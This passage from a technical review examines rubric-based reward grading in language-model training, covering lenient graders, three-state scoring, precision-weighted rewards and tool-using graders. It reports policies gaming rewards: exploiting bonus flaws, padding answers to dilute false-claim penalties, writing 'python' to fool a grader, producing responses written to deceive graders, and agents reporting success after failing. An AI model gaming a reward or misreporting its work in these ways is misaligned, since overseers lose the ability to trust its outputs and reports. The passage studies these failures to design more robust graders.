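The first condition for a misleading reward is therefore that the policy can produce plausible claims that it does not know to be true. Language models do this easily, and the problem can grow as they improve. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors in training, describes a grader without a reference answer that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. The value of f thus depends on the model being graded as well as the grader, so a developer who measures it on the base model's answers may underestimate it for the trained policy.

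Policies also vary in whether and how soon they exploit a flaw in the reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave an otherwise ordinary rubric reward a known flaw, a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as particular words or praise of the answer itself. The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478, and never did in the other two.

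Features that often accompanied good answers tended to be exploited sooner. On instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit the bonus for particular words at step 116, but didn't begin to exploit the bonus for self-praise, which was more common in poor answers, until step 478. There were only six runs, but a plausible explanation is that training on good answers also reinforces whatever tends to appear in them. Good medical answers often contain doses, drug names and mechanisms, so a policy learning to write such answers would also write many false versions of these details during training.

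The second condition is that much of the rubric's weight lies on criteria that leave the grader to supply the correct fact. If the criterion states the fact, f should be close to 0. Otherwise, f depends on what the grader knows.

Careless reading by the grader also raises f, even when the criterion states the fact. In most of the wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues collected, something was missing from the answer. In such cases the policy learns that a vague or partial statement is enough. This is less dangerous than learning a false statement, but the policy still doesn't learn to include the required detail.

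The third condition is that nothing penalises added errors, for example when a false sentence falls outside every criterion. An added sentence can then gain points but not lose them, so longer answers earn more on average. This probably explains much of why the policy trained with the strong grader wrote answers almost three times as long.

Rewards can remain unreliable even when false claims are penalized. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical model trained to avoid false claims, warns that a policy can game a penalty based on the share of claims that are false. For example, if 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, adding 10 obvious truths cuts the false share from 20% to 10% without correcting anything.

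### When the gap does little harm

A grader that credits mentions can still improve a policy that can already explain the subject correctly. Suppose four of the six pregnancy answers had given the right explanation and two had given none. The lenient and accurate graders would then have agreed on all six, and both would have trained the policy to include an explanation it could give but sometimes left out. Some of the early gains on HealthBench under the weak grader may have come from this effect.

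The gap also does little harm when the criterion requires only a mention, or when a bare mention earns no credit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found no reversal on writing tasks, where two judges who did not see a rubric preferred the trained policy in at least 98% of the pairs they could decide. Extra detail carries less risk in a short story because few people would read one for medical accuracy.

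The science results are harder to interpret because the same two judges disagreed almost completely, even though bare mentions earned no credit there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges seem to have weighed these qualities differently.

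Finally, random errors do much less harm than errors the policy can cause. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the mathematics training questions. The policy still reached 72.0% accuracy on a standard test, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards, although a different model collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, on arithmetic, the grader wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write the word, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader.

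Accepting mentions is an error of the second kind, because the policy can cause it by adding a plausible claim. It is milder than the "python" flaw, since a plausible claim is sometimes true and an explanation is usually more useful than an irrelevant word. But it still makes a grader's overall accuracy a poor predictor of how training will turn out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reached the same conclusion in controlled experiments, where neither the overall error rate nor J reliably predicted how training went.

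Accuracy thresholds from one setting may not apply in another. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, graders that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on only 75.8% of science verdicts, yet the science policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader still improved, with its reward from the panel rising from 0.30 to 0.36 by step 250.

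## Does it help to score wrong content differently from missing content?

When "met" and "not met" are the only verdicts, a policy that guesses the dose of adrenaline scores no lower for a wrong dose than for leaving the dose out. Three-state scoring penalizes the wrong dose. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a medical model. Its grader labels each criterion correct, missing or wrong, for +1, 0 or −1, and the reward is the average over all criteria, minus a penalty for very long answers.

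To count as "correct", an answer must state or clearly imply the required content and get it right. "Wrong" covers false statements, fabrications, contradictions and a wrong value in place of the right one, but not loose or overly general wording. Of the five adrenaline answers, the one that gives 500 micrograms would score +1, the two that give no dose would score 0, and the one that gives 5 mg would score −1. The answer that gives both doses should also score −1, because the grader's instructions count self-contradiction as an error.

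The difference also affects training. For the six answers about haemoglobin in pregnancy, an accurate grader with two verdicts gave false and missing explanations the same advantage. With three labels, correct explanations get +1.22, missing ones 0 and false ones −1.22. *TruthRL* (2025), which scored whole answers to factual questions with three labels, also argues that GRPO can't distinguish abstentions from false answers under a two-valued reward.

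### When a guess pays

Suppose a policy could add a claim that is right with probability p. Leaving it out earns 0, and with two verdicts stating it never lowers the average reward. With three labels and an accurate grader, stating it earns

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

which is positive only when p exceeds 1/2.

A different penalty would move this threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the general rule that a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only above confidence t. A developer who wants the policy to state a dose only when its confidence is above 90% would need a penalty of 9. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, which seems too lenient for a drug that can kill.

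The threshold also depends on the grader. If it accepts a share f of wrong claims as correct and labels the rest wrong, a wrong claim earns f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1 on average. Stating the claim then pays when

p > (1 − 2f) / (2 − 2f)

| Share of wrong claims accepted (f) | Claim pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

Once the grader accepts half of all wrong claims, guessing again carries no expected penalty. Labelling wrong claims as missing has a similar but weaker effect. If the grader accepts 30% of wrong claims and labels another 20% as missing, the confidence threshold for guessing drops from 0.29 to 0.17.

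Graders can also give credit for missing content. *MetaRubric* tested this on 1,000 answers that had passed during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that one criterion required, and the graders judged the answers again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the answers it had credited when intact, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. Some of these answers probably didn't deserve credit even before the deletion. Still, a grader like this doesn't reliably distinguish correct content from missing content, and three-state scoring depends on that distinction as much as on the one between missing and wrong. If an answer can get credit without making a claim, making one is worthwhile only if it is likely to score higher, so the policy may learn to stay vague.

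### Fewer wrong answers, fewer right ones

A penalty for errors can teach a model to say too little. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on short factual questions with different rewards and tested it on biomedical questions. The last column below is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which equals the average three-state score multiplied by 100.

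| Training reward | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 1, anything else 0 | 66.0% | 0% | 34.0% | 32.0 |
| Right +1, abstained 0, wrong −1 | 39.0% | 57.0% | 4.0% | 35.0 |
| KARL | 57.7% | 32.8% | 9.5% | 48.2 |

Three-state training, which uses a reward of +1, 0 or −1, removed most of the wrong answers but also lowered right answers by 27 points. Even when scored by that reward, it barely improved on ordinary training. The KARL model scored much higher on the same measure, so three-state training had not produced the best behaviour possible under its own reward.

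Gao and colleagues trace this to the start of training, when many groups contain wrong answers and abstentions but no right answer. Abstaining always gets a positive advantage in such a group, so the policy learns to abstain before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal and learning stops. KARL rewards abstention only when no answer in the group is right and penalises it otherwise. Its first training stage also uses the ordinary reward for part of the data.

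A long medical answer is probably less exposed to this trap, because a policy that leaves out one doubtful claim can still earn credit on the other criteria. But training still pushes the policy to leave claims out. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a reward that depended only on whether a long answer was free of unsupported sentences. The share of answers that met this standard rose from 21.4% to 41.2%, while the score for covering a checklist of relevant points fell from 0.459 to 0.334. Rewarding only coverage lowered the share to 9.7% and raised the coverage score to 0.546.

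*Baichuan-M3* phases the penalty in. It is close to zero while the task reward is below 0.75 and close to its full size above 0.95, so the policy learns to write good answers before it is penalized much for errors. With a grader that could search for evidence, the share of claims that the evidence refuted fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. This is fairly good evidence that a penalty can reduce false claims in answers without removing much of their content, at least when the grader can look things up.

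### Two right and one wrong

Averaging the labels creates another problem, because answers with different labels can earn the same score. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an answer with (+1, +1, −1) and an answer with (+1, 0, 0) both earn 1/3.

In the adrenaline example, the first answer could say to call for help and keep the patient from standing, but recommend 5 mg. The second could give only the right dose. With two verdicts, the dangerous answer would score higher, 2/3 to 1/3, so a tie is an improvement, but a reader in an emergency would be far better off with the second answer.

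Weighting the criteria would break this tie. With the original example's weights of 5, 3 and 2, the overdose answer would earn 0 and the short answer 0.5. *ConRub-Med* gives all criteria equal weight, so the models that write the rubrics don't have to rate importance.

False claims that fall outside the specific criteria are a separate problem. Every rubric in *ConRub-Med* includes a general criterion for factual correctness, but rubrics average 11.5 criteria, so going from "correct" to "wrong" on one of them lowers the score by only about 0.17.

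The method breaks ties only when all eight answers in a group earn exactly the same reward. The grader model then compares the answers in pairs, in both orders, and a consistent preference becomes the training signal. This happened in 847 of 15,456 groups, and in about four fifths of those, every answer had full or nearly full marks.

In one of these groups, the labels failed to separate a right answer from a wrong one. The question asked for the radiation dose rate one foot from a neutron source, and one criterion gave the correct value, 2.14 millirem per hour. One answer reached that value. Another multiplied the result by 3,600 in a mistaken unit conversion and got 7,690. Grading each answer alone, the model labelled all seven criteria correct for both, although the label "wrong" was available and the criterion contained the correct value. When the same model compared the two answers side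 by side, it chose the right one whichever came first, so it was able to tell them apart.

### A small gain in a single run

Zhu and colleagues compared two-verdict and three-state scoring with the same rubrics, prompts and starting model, Qwen3-4B. Their two-verdict grader already had to reject medically wrong content, so the comparison mainly tests the penalty for wrong content. The table leaves out the pairwise comparisons, which they added afterwards.

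| Benchmark | Before training | Two verdicts | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 6.30 | 32.71 | 36.40 |
| DiagnosisArena | 40.70 | 43.80 | 47.10 |
| PubMedQA | 76.40 | 64.80 | 71.60 |
| MedMCQA | 57.52 | 57.97 | 56.97 |
| **Average of six medical benchmarks** | **45.98** | **49.26** | **51.51** |
| **Average of three general benchmarks** | **70.59** | **64.69** | **62.96** |

With three-state scoring, the medical average rose by 2.25 points. Half of that gain came from PubMedQA, where the two-verdict run had scored unusually low. Three other two-verdict runs, each using rubrics from a single model, scored between 71.6 and 72.6 on PubMedQA, so three-state scoring only brought the score back to the usual level. The 3.69-point gain on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, is better evidence that three-state scoring helps. On the general benchmarks, scores changed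 little or declined.

Each row of the comparison comes from one training run, and there is reason to think runs vary a lot. The score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 44.36 to 74.68 when pairwise comparisons were added, even though they supplied a training signal in only 90 groups (0.58% of the total). The effect may be real, since it appeared at all four checkpoints examined. But if such a small change to training can move a benchmark by 30 points, a difference of two to four points between two runs could easily be chance.

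None of these benchmarks counts false claims either. Most are multiple-choice tests, and HealthBench-Hard largely rewards coverage. The closest evidence is answer length. Near the end of training, answers averaged 5,223 tokens with two labels and 4,738 with three. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the penalty made adding doubtful content less rewarding, which is plausible but untested.

### Charging for every sentence

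*Eat Your Precision* attaches the cost to sentences instead of criteria, so a false sentence can lower the reward even if no criterion mentions its subject. The method, called FORK, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence and discards greetings, headings and transitions.
2. The grader checks the rubric as usual. The weighted share of criteria met is the coverage.
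3. For each criterion met, the grader identifies the units that earned the verdict. They share one point of credit equally, so two sentences that both give the adrenaline dose get half a point each. The grader then sets a minimum credit for that particular answer, and units that reach it count as necessary unless they repeat an earlier one.
4. In a separate step, the grader judges whether each unit is factually correct. It can also choose "uncertain" for a claim it can't confirm, and its instructions warn that a plausible claim is not a confirmed one.
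5. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

The reward combines precision P and coverage C in an F-beta score:

F = (1 + β²)PC / (β²P + C)

A β above 1 gives coverage more weight, and at β = 1 the formula is the ordinary harmonic mean. The reward is close to zero if either P or C is.

Suppose an answer has 20 units, half of them necessary and correct, and a coverage of 0.5. Its reward at β = 1 is 0.5. The policy then adds a sentence guessing at a criterion worth 0.04 of the total weight, which is about average for RubricHub.

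| Added sentence | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| True, and credited | +0.032 |
| False, and both checks reject it | −0.012 |
| False, but the coverage check credits it | +0.006 |
| False, and both checks accept it | +0.032 |

In this example, a guess raises the expected reward when it has more than about a 28% chance of being right, so guessing is deterred less than under three-state scoring with an accurate grader. The third row is more worrying because it shows that a false sentence can raise the reward even when the factual check catches it. The coverage check counts the mention as fulfilment, and the gain in coverage outweighs the loss in precision.

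FORK is much better at discouraging padding. Adding ten superfluous sentences to that answer would leave its coverage unchanged but cut its precision from 0.5 to 0.33 and its reward from 0.5 to 0.4.

### What FORK changed

*Eat Your Precision* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical part of RubricHub with several rewards. GPT-5.4 measured coverage and precision. It also compared each trained model's answers with the base model's, using the rubric-free prompt of Mahmoud and colleagues.

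| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate over base | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric reward | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Standard plus two generic criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| The same two criteria, judged per unit | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
| Preference between whole answers | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
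| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept most of the added coverage and more than doubled the precision. The paper's abstract compares the 68.0% with 10.6%, but the 10.6% is the result for OnlineRubrics, a method that adds new criteria during training, not for the standard reward. In science, with β = 1.25, the win rate rose from 38.6% to 61.5%.

Higher precision doesn't necessarily mean fewer false claims, because a true but unnecessary sentence also lowers precision. The ratings for factual correctness, on a scale from 1 to 7, are more informative. The base model scored 4.90, training with the standard reward lowered this to 3.77, and training with FORK lowered it only to 4.81. FORK prevented nearly all of the decline that ordinary rubric training caused, but it didn't make the answers more accurate than they were before training.

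Some of that may be the effect of shorter answers, since the judge bases the rating on the number of errors. The standard policy had become very repetitive. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, it answered, signed off as "Qwen", then started again with a longer version of the same advice, and did this several times. Removing the repetition would improve most ratings even if the grader could not recognise any false claims. *Eat Your Precision* has no run with only the necessity check or only the factual check, so the contribution of each is unknown.

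In the run that used preferences between whole answers, the grader compared each new answer with one from the base model on coverage, correctness and necessity, and the policy earned 1 for a win. The resulting policy won almost as often as FORK, even though the grader didn't score any sentence separately, but its coverage was five points lower.

### Why two generic criteria did so little

The simplest remedy for false content is to add a criterion against it. *Eat Your Precision* added two criteria, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and another requiring that "every claim is correct and supported". The win rate rose from 3.1% to 4.3%, while the rating for factual correctness went from 3.77 to 3.76.

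One likely reason is that a single verdict covers the whole answer. If the policy removes four of an answer's five errors, the verdict is still "not met", so the improvement is not rewarded. Long answers make this worse. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being correct, a 20-sentence answer has a 36% chance of being free of errors, but a 60-sentence answer has only a 5% chance. In a group of 16 answers of 60 sentences each, there is a 47% chance that every answer contains an error. Even a perfect grader would then give all 16 the same verdict, and the criterion would have no effect on which answers the update favours.

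Another possible reason is that two criteria carry little weight in a RubricHub rubric, which has about 26 on average. More weight alone probably wouldn't be enough, though, since giving the existing absence-based criteria more weight had helped little.

Judging the same two qualities unit by unit raised the win rate to 44.0%. Removing a single error now increases the reward a little, so the policy can improve gradually. That run also replaced the weighted sum with the harmonic mean, so the finer judgements may not account for the whole gain. The result still shows that requiring factual correctness can have very different effects depending on how the requirement is built into the reward.

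### How much coverage should make up for errors

Researchers disagree about how to combine precision and coverage. When *Eat Your Precision* replaced the harmonic mean of the two with a simple average, precision rose slightly, from 53.2% to 55.3%, but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%, because the policy could make up for low coverage with high precision.

Wang and colleagues got their best balance from a weighted sum. Half of the reward depended on the absence of unsupported sentences, 40% on coverage, and 10% on whether a judge preferred the answer to one from the base model. For Qwen3-4B, this raised the share of answers without unsupported sentences from 21.4% to 27.3% and the coverage score from 0.459 to 0.499. Because a single unsupported sentence reduces their accuracy score to zero, multiplying that score by coverage would give an otherwise excellent answer no reward. FORK's precision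 falls gradually, so a strict combination such as multiplication is less risky.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a study of customer support agents, took the opposite approach. False claims remained common when answers were scored by the harmonic mean of precision and coverage, so the researchers made precision a multiplier. An answer with precision p, the share of its claims that are supported, scores 0.3p if it covers nothing and p if it covers everything. If half of an answer's claims are unsupported but its coverage is complete, it scores 0.67 under the harmonic mean and 0.5 under the multiplier. The stricter rule makes sense for a support agent, which can do harm by inventing a refund policy and can usually pass a difficult question to a person.

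*MetaRubric* is stricter about giving credit but has no negative scores for individual claims. Its grader rates whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required information and whether the evidence supports it, and the criterion earns the lowest of the three ratings. A wrong number counts as containing the information but earns nothing, just like an omission. To discourage guessing, the method also caps the whole reward according to how well the evidence supports the answer's claims overall. Removing the support checks lowered scores by 1.22 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.59 on a dental imaging benchmark, again with one training run per setting.

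### The grader still has to recognise the error

Three-state scoring and FORK both change the penalty for an error, but only if the grader detects it. *Eat Your Precision* compared five candidate graders with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 answers from the base model.

| Candidate grader | Correlation on factual correctness | Correlation on necessity |
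|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.350 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0.542 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.579 | 0.447 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.677 | 0.563 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.703 | 0.534 |

The researchers chose the last of these for training. A correlation of 0.703 is good for a grader of its size, but the grader can still miss many errors. If a tenth of all sentences are false and the grader flags a tenth of all sentences, it would miss about 27% of the false ones at a correlation of 0.703 and about 58% at 0.350.

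Under three-state scoring, if the grader missed 27% of wrong claims, a guess would need only about a 0.32 chance of being right to raise the expected reward, down from 0.50. If it missed 58%, there would be no threshold, because even wrong claims would earn a small positive reward on average. The real error rates may be higher, since the comparison can't reveal mistakes that the three reference models share with the candidates. They may also rise during training, because the penalty reduces only the wrong claims that the grader catches, so it will miss a growing share of those that remain.

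## Can a grader be given the means to check a claim?

When a grader doesn't know the right dose of adrenaline, the simplest remedy is to put the dose in the criterion.

### Writing the fact into the criterion

"States the correct adult dose of intramuscular adrenaline for anaphylaxis" could become:

> The answer recommends 500 micrograms of adrenaline, injected into muscle, as the dose for an adult. The same amount in other units, such as 0.5 mg or 0.5 mL of a 1 mg/mL solution, also counts, but no other amount does. The criterion is not met if the answer also recommends a different adult dose for injection into muscle. The answer may warn against a wrong dose.

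A grader can apply this to the five adrenaline answers just by reading them. Only the answer that gives 500 micrograms and nothing else passes. The last two sentences deal with the answer that later contradicts itself.

The new wording could still wrongly fail an answer that tells a patient to use an auto-injector and mentions its dose, because most auto-injectors for adults deliver 300 micrograms. The rubric writer has to know this to add an exception. Rewriting the criterion therefore means that the writer needs the knowledge instead of the grader, but the writer only has to supply it once per question.

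Estimates also need a tolerance. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a criterion that accepts any value within 5% of $102.1 billion, or roughly $97 billion to $107 billion. Without that range, a grader would have to decide how much rounding to allow.

Language models can do some of this writing if they can look facts up. The system in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) turns a medical question into three to five searches of authoritative websites and splits the results into single facts. It writes criteria from those facts and from what the user seems to need, then checks the criteria against both.

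To test the criteria, GPT-4.1 made one clinically important change to a good answer, such as removing a contraindication or adding unfounded reassurance. It then scored the original and the altered answer side by side.

| Criteria | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5% | 78.7% | 2.8% |
| Generic | 27.8% | 70.4% | 1.8% |
| Written by GPT-4o from the question alone | 30.4% | 68.6% | 1.0% |
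| Written from retrieved evidence | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |

The retrieved criteria did best, but most pairs still tied. One likely reason is that these criteria covered only 50.2% of what the physicians' rubrics required, though GPT-4o's covered even less, at 40.8%. As in Farrow and colleagues' tests with inserted errors, a grader can't penalise a change that no criterion addresses.

Retrieved facts may also explain only part of the result. Coverage fell by 0.4 points when Chen and colleagues removed the step that splits the evidence into facts, and by 14.6 points when they removed the step that works out what the user needs.

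### Comparing the answer with an expert's entry

A grader can also compare what an answer says on each point with what an expert wrote. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,050 cases in 11 kinds of professional work, such as summarising lawsuits and writing clinical notes. Each kind of work has a checklist that experts designed or validated, and each case has a reference text written by a person.

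For each checklist item, one model extracts what the answer says, or records "N/A" if the answer says nothing about it. GPT-4o then compares this entry with the corresponding entry from the expert's reference text. Recall is the share of items where the answer's entry contains everything in the expert's entry. Precision is the share where the expert's entry contains everything in the answer's.

The second direction helps detect contradictions. If the expert's entry is "500 micrograms" and the answer's is "500 micrograms, later 5 mg", the answer passes the recall test because it contains the right dose. It fails the precision test because the expert's entry does not include 5 mg.

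The models mentioned many more checklist items than they fulfilled correctly. Their answers covered more than 67% of the items, but the best model's average F1 score was only 26.8%. When summarising companies' environmental and social reports, models that covered more items even tended to have lower F1 scores.

Not all of the gap comes from false content, because an entry can also fail for being less detailed than the expert's or for adding something true that the expert left out. The 11 models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably score higher. Still, the comparison is good evidence that coverage alone is a poor indicator of correctness in this kind of work.

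Most of the checks on the method compared models with each other. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on the comparisons at a κ of 0.81 to 0.89. This shows that the task is clear enough for two models to do consistently, but not that experts would agree with them. The method also ignores anything outside the checklist, so a false sentence on another subject does not lower the score.

A related method, DeCE, checks precision and recall in separate workflows. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), DeCE agrees with experts more closely than a grader that gives each answer a single score.

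### Quotations that code can confirm

If no expert's entry exists, a developer can at least make the grader show its evidence. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a grading system that does this. A model first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist. The grader then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence follows the rule for that type of item, and a statistical model converts the marks to the scale that human markers use.

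Hong and colleagues tested their system without the evidence step on two sets of student essays, a set of summaries and a set of texts generated from data. Agreement with human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, fell by 0.020 to 0.052 across the four sets. Each difference is within the margin of error, so the evidence step probably helps only a little, if at all. None of these tasks depends much on specialist facts, and the researchers acknowledge that their method can't change the grader's knowledge.

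Nagl separates three questions about a quotation: whether the passage exists, whether it means what the grader says it means, and whether it justifies the points. Searching the text can answer only the first. For example, a law student may state a rule in order to reject it, and a search would still find the quoted passage.

Checking that a grader's quotations appear in the answer should help most when the grader credits something the answer never states. Even then, the grader may quote a nearby sentence that only implies the required content.

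Nagl also recommends treating a failed quotation as the grader's error, which should lead to another run or a human decision but never to a deduction. The same rule would make sense in training, where a correct answer would otherwise lose reward whenever the grader misquoted a sentence.

### Graders that open files and run calculations

A grader can't check some criteria by reading alone. To check whether a spreadsheet's valuation follows from its inputs, for example, a grader has to open the file and redo the calculation. Dücker and colleagues studied this with AI agents that produce spreadsheets, slides and documents for investment banking, in tasks that take a banker five hours on average.

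Their benchmark has 2,464 criteria for 24 tasks, with one agent's attempt at each task. Two investment bankers independently judged every criterion in the original files and agreed on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer settled the disagreements. In the final verdicts, 66.3% of the criteria were met.

Before designing a grader, the researchers had a language model describe what a grader would have to do to check each criterion, and they grouped the descriptions into nine capabilities. The table shows how common each capability is and how often two graders, AutoRubric and Gandalf, were wrong. AutoRubric reads the transcript of the agent's work, including the commands it ran, but can't open the files. Gandalf, which the researchers built, can open them.

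| What the grader has to do | Share of criteria | AutoRubric errors | Gandalf errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a figure from its inputs | 21.2% | 11.8% | 7.0% |
| Inspect layout and visual style | 16.5% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Compare a figure with the brief or source data | 16.2% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Confirm that required sections and files exist | 13.1% | 7.0% | 4.9% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 9.2% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
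| Check labels and titles | 9.1% | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Check disclosures and whether claims fit the analysis | 5.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
| Check dates and their order | 5.0% | 11.1% | 7.0% |
| Check accounting signs and conventions | 4.6% | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| **All criteria** | **100%** | **11.1%** | **9.2%** |

Dücker and colleagues derived three principles from these capabilities. The grader should choose its own steps for each criterion, because two similar criteria can require different files and tools. It should work in the same software environment as the agent but be unable to change the agent's work. It should also receive the conventions of the field through a separate channel, so that the rubric writer doesn't have to repeat them in every criterion.

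Opening the files reduced errors by only about two percentage points overall. The benefit was larger for calculations, dates and accounting, where a grader has something to work out. It was probably small elsewhere because the transcript already records much of what the agent wrote into the files. There was no statistically clear difference between the two graders in how many unfulfilled criteria they accepted. The study is therefore modest evidence that tools make a grader more accurate, and weak evidence that they stop it from accepting criteria that are mentioned but not fulfilled.

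The benefit depends on the grading model and the task. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf had an F1 score of 0.864 for "not met" verdicts, and Archipelago, a grader that converts the files to text, had almost the same score, 0.852. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored 0.892 and Archipelago 0.765. In a second set of tasks, where agents managed calendars and sent messages, Archipelago was wrong on 21.8% of criteria, AutoRubric on 7.6% and Gandalf on 5.3%. Gandalf could directly check the state of the applications, which may not appear in the text of a file.

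The separate guidance channel had no measurable effect on F1. It contained one document of banking conventions and inspection rules for all 24 tasks, with no answers to individual tasks. With this guidance, the share of criteria that Gandalf marked "not met" rose by 2.2 percentage points. Gandalf caught more unfulfilled criteria but also rejected more fulfilled ones. Dücker and colleagues suggest that the guidance was partly redundant because many criteria already stated the expected value. General guidance may matter more when the criteria don't state the facts.

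The choice of model had a much clearer effect on the kind of error. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf accepted about 14% of unfulfilled criteria and rejected about 7% of fulfilled ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it accepted only about 3% of unfulfilled criteria but rejected about 16% of fulfilled ones. The F1 scores were close, at 0.864 and 0.849, but the difference in errors could matter in training, because accepting bad work can reinforce it, while rejecting good work mainly slows learning. The researchers did not train a policy with either version.

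### Evidence before the agent's own account

Agents that use a web browser sometimes report success when they have failed. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that first scores the agent's record of its actions, then scores it again with the relevant screenshots. When the record and the screenshots conflict, the grader relies on the screenshots. In one case, an agent lost a point because it had copied the brand name "Cardon" as "Caron".

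On 140 attempts that people had labelled, this grader accepted 1% of the failed ones. Two older graders, WebVoyager and WebJudge, accepted 45% and 22%. Switching the older graders to the same model, GPT-5.2, cut those rates to 10% and 7%, so the newer model explains much of the difference. But the upgraded graders also rejected 44% and 57% of successful attempts, compared with 32% for the new design.

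The wording of the criteria also mattered, since access to evidence is less useful when a criterion tests for the wrong thing. Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with people during development. They removed requirements that the task had never stated and separated criteria that penalised the same mistake twice.

### Programs for criteria with exact answers

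Once a grader has found a number, an ordinary program can compare it with the right one. For adrenaline, a language model could list every adult intramuscular dose that the answer recommends. The program would convert each dose d to micrograms and pass the answer if the list has at least one entry and every entry satisfies

|d − 500| ≤ tolerance

With a tolerance of zero, the list {500} passes and {5,000}, {500, 5,000} and an empty list fail.

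*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this division of labour to train a model on questions about images. If a criterion has an exact answer, such as a time, a list or a position in the image, a language model extracts the value from the policy's response and a program checks it. A language model judges the remaining criteria against a written reference.

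The extracting model isn't given the right answer, because it might copy that instead of extracting the answer in the response. It also isn't allowed to record a judgement as a value, such as "The man is wearing a red hat: true". The program could compare that value, but the language model would already have made the judgement.

To test the grader, the researchers wrote 1,000 faulty responses. The table shows how often it gave undeserved credit.

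| Faulty response | Program, right answer hidden | Program, right answer visible | No program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to deceive the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

The program helped only when the right answer was hidden from the extracting model. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about 95% in all three settings, so a test without faulty responses would not have shown the difference.

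The program compares values exactly, but this method can still fail when the language model extracts the wrong value for it to compare. For example, a response with no final answer may mention the right value in its working, and the model may extract that value as if it were the conclusion. On responses written to deceive the grader, the false-positive rate was higher for criteria checked by the program (21.4%) than for those judged by the language model (13.7%).

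Training with the new method raised the average score on 15 benchmarks more than training with a reward based only on exact answers. The model scored 73.5 before training. With three sets of training questions, the exact-answer reward raised this to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4, while the new method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The new method also gave no reward to responses that clearly failed an essential criterion and changed how scores were scaled, so the program may not account for the whole gain.

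About 61% of the criteria in the researchers' grader-training data had exact answers. The questions were mostly about mathematics, puzzles, charts and documents. The share is probably lower in medical advice, where a program can check a dose but not whether an explanation of it makes sense.

### Expert review of the criteria

All of these methods depend on someone getting the criterion right, and even a program will reward an overdose if its target is wrong.

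Language models can catch some of these mistakes before training. In the medical study by Zhu and colleagues, a model reviewed each rubric and rejected it if the criteria contained a serious medical error or conflicted badly with the reference answer. This review could catch a typing error in the dose, but is less likely to catch a false belief that the reviewing model shares with the models that wrote the criteria.

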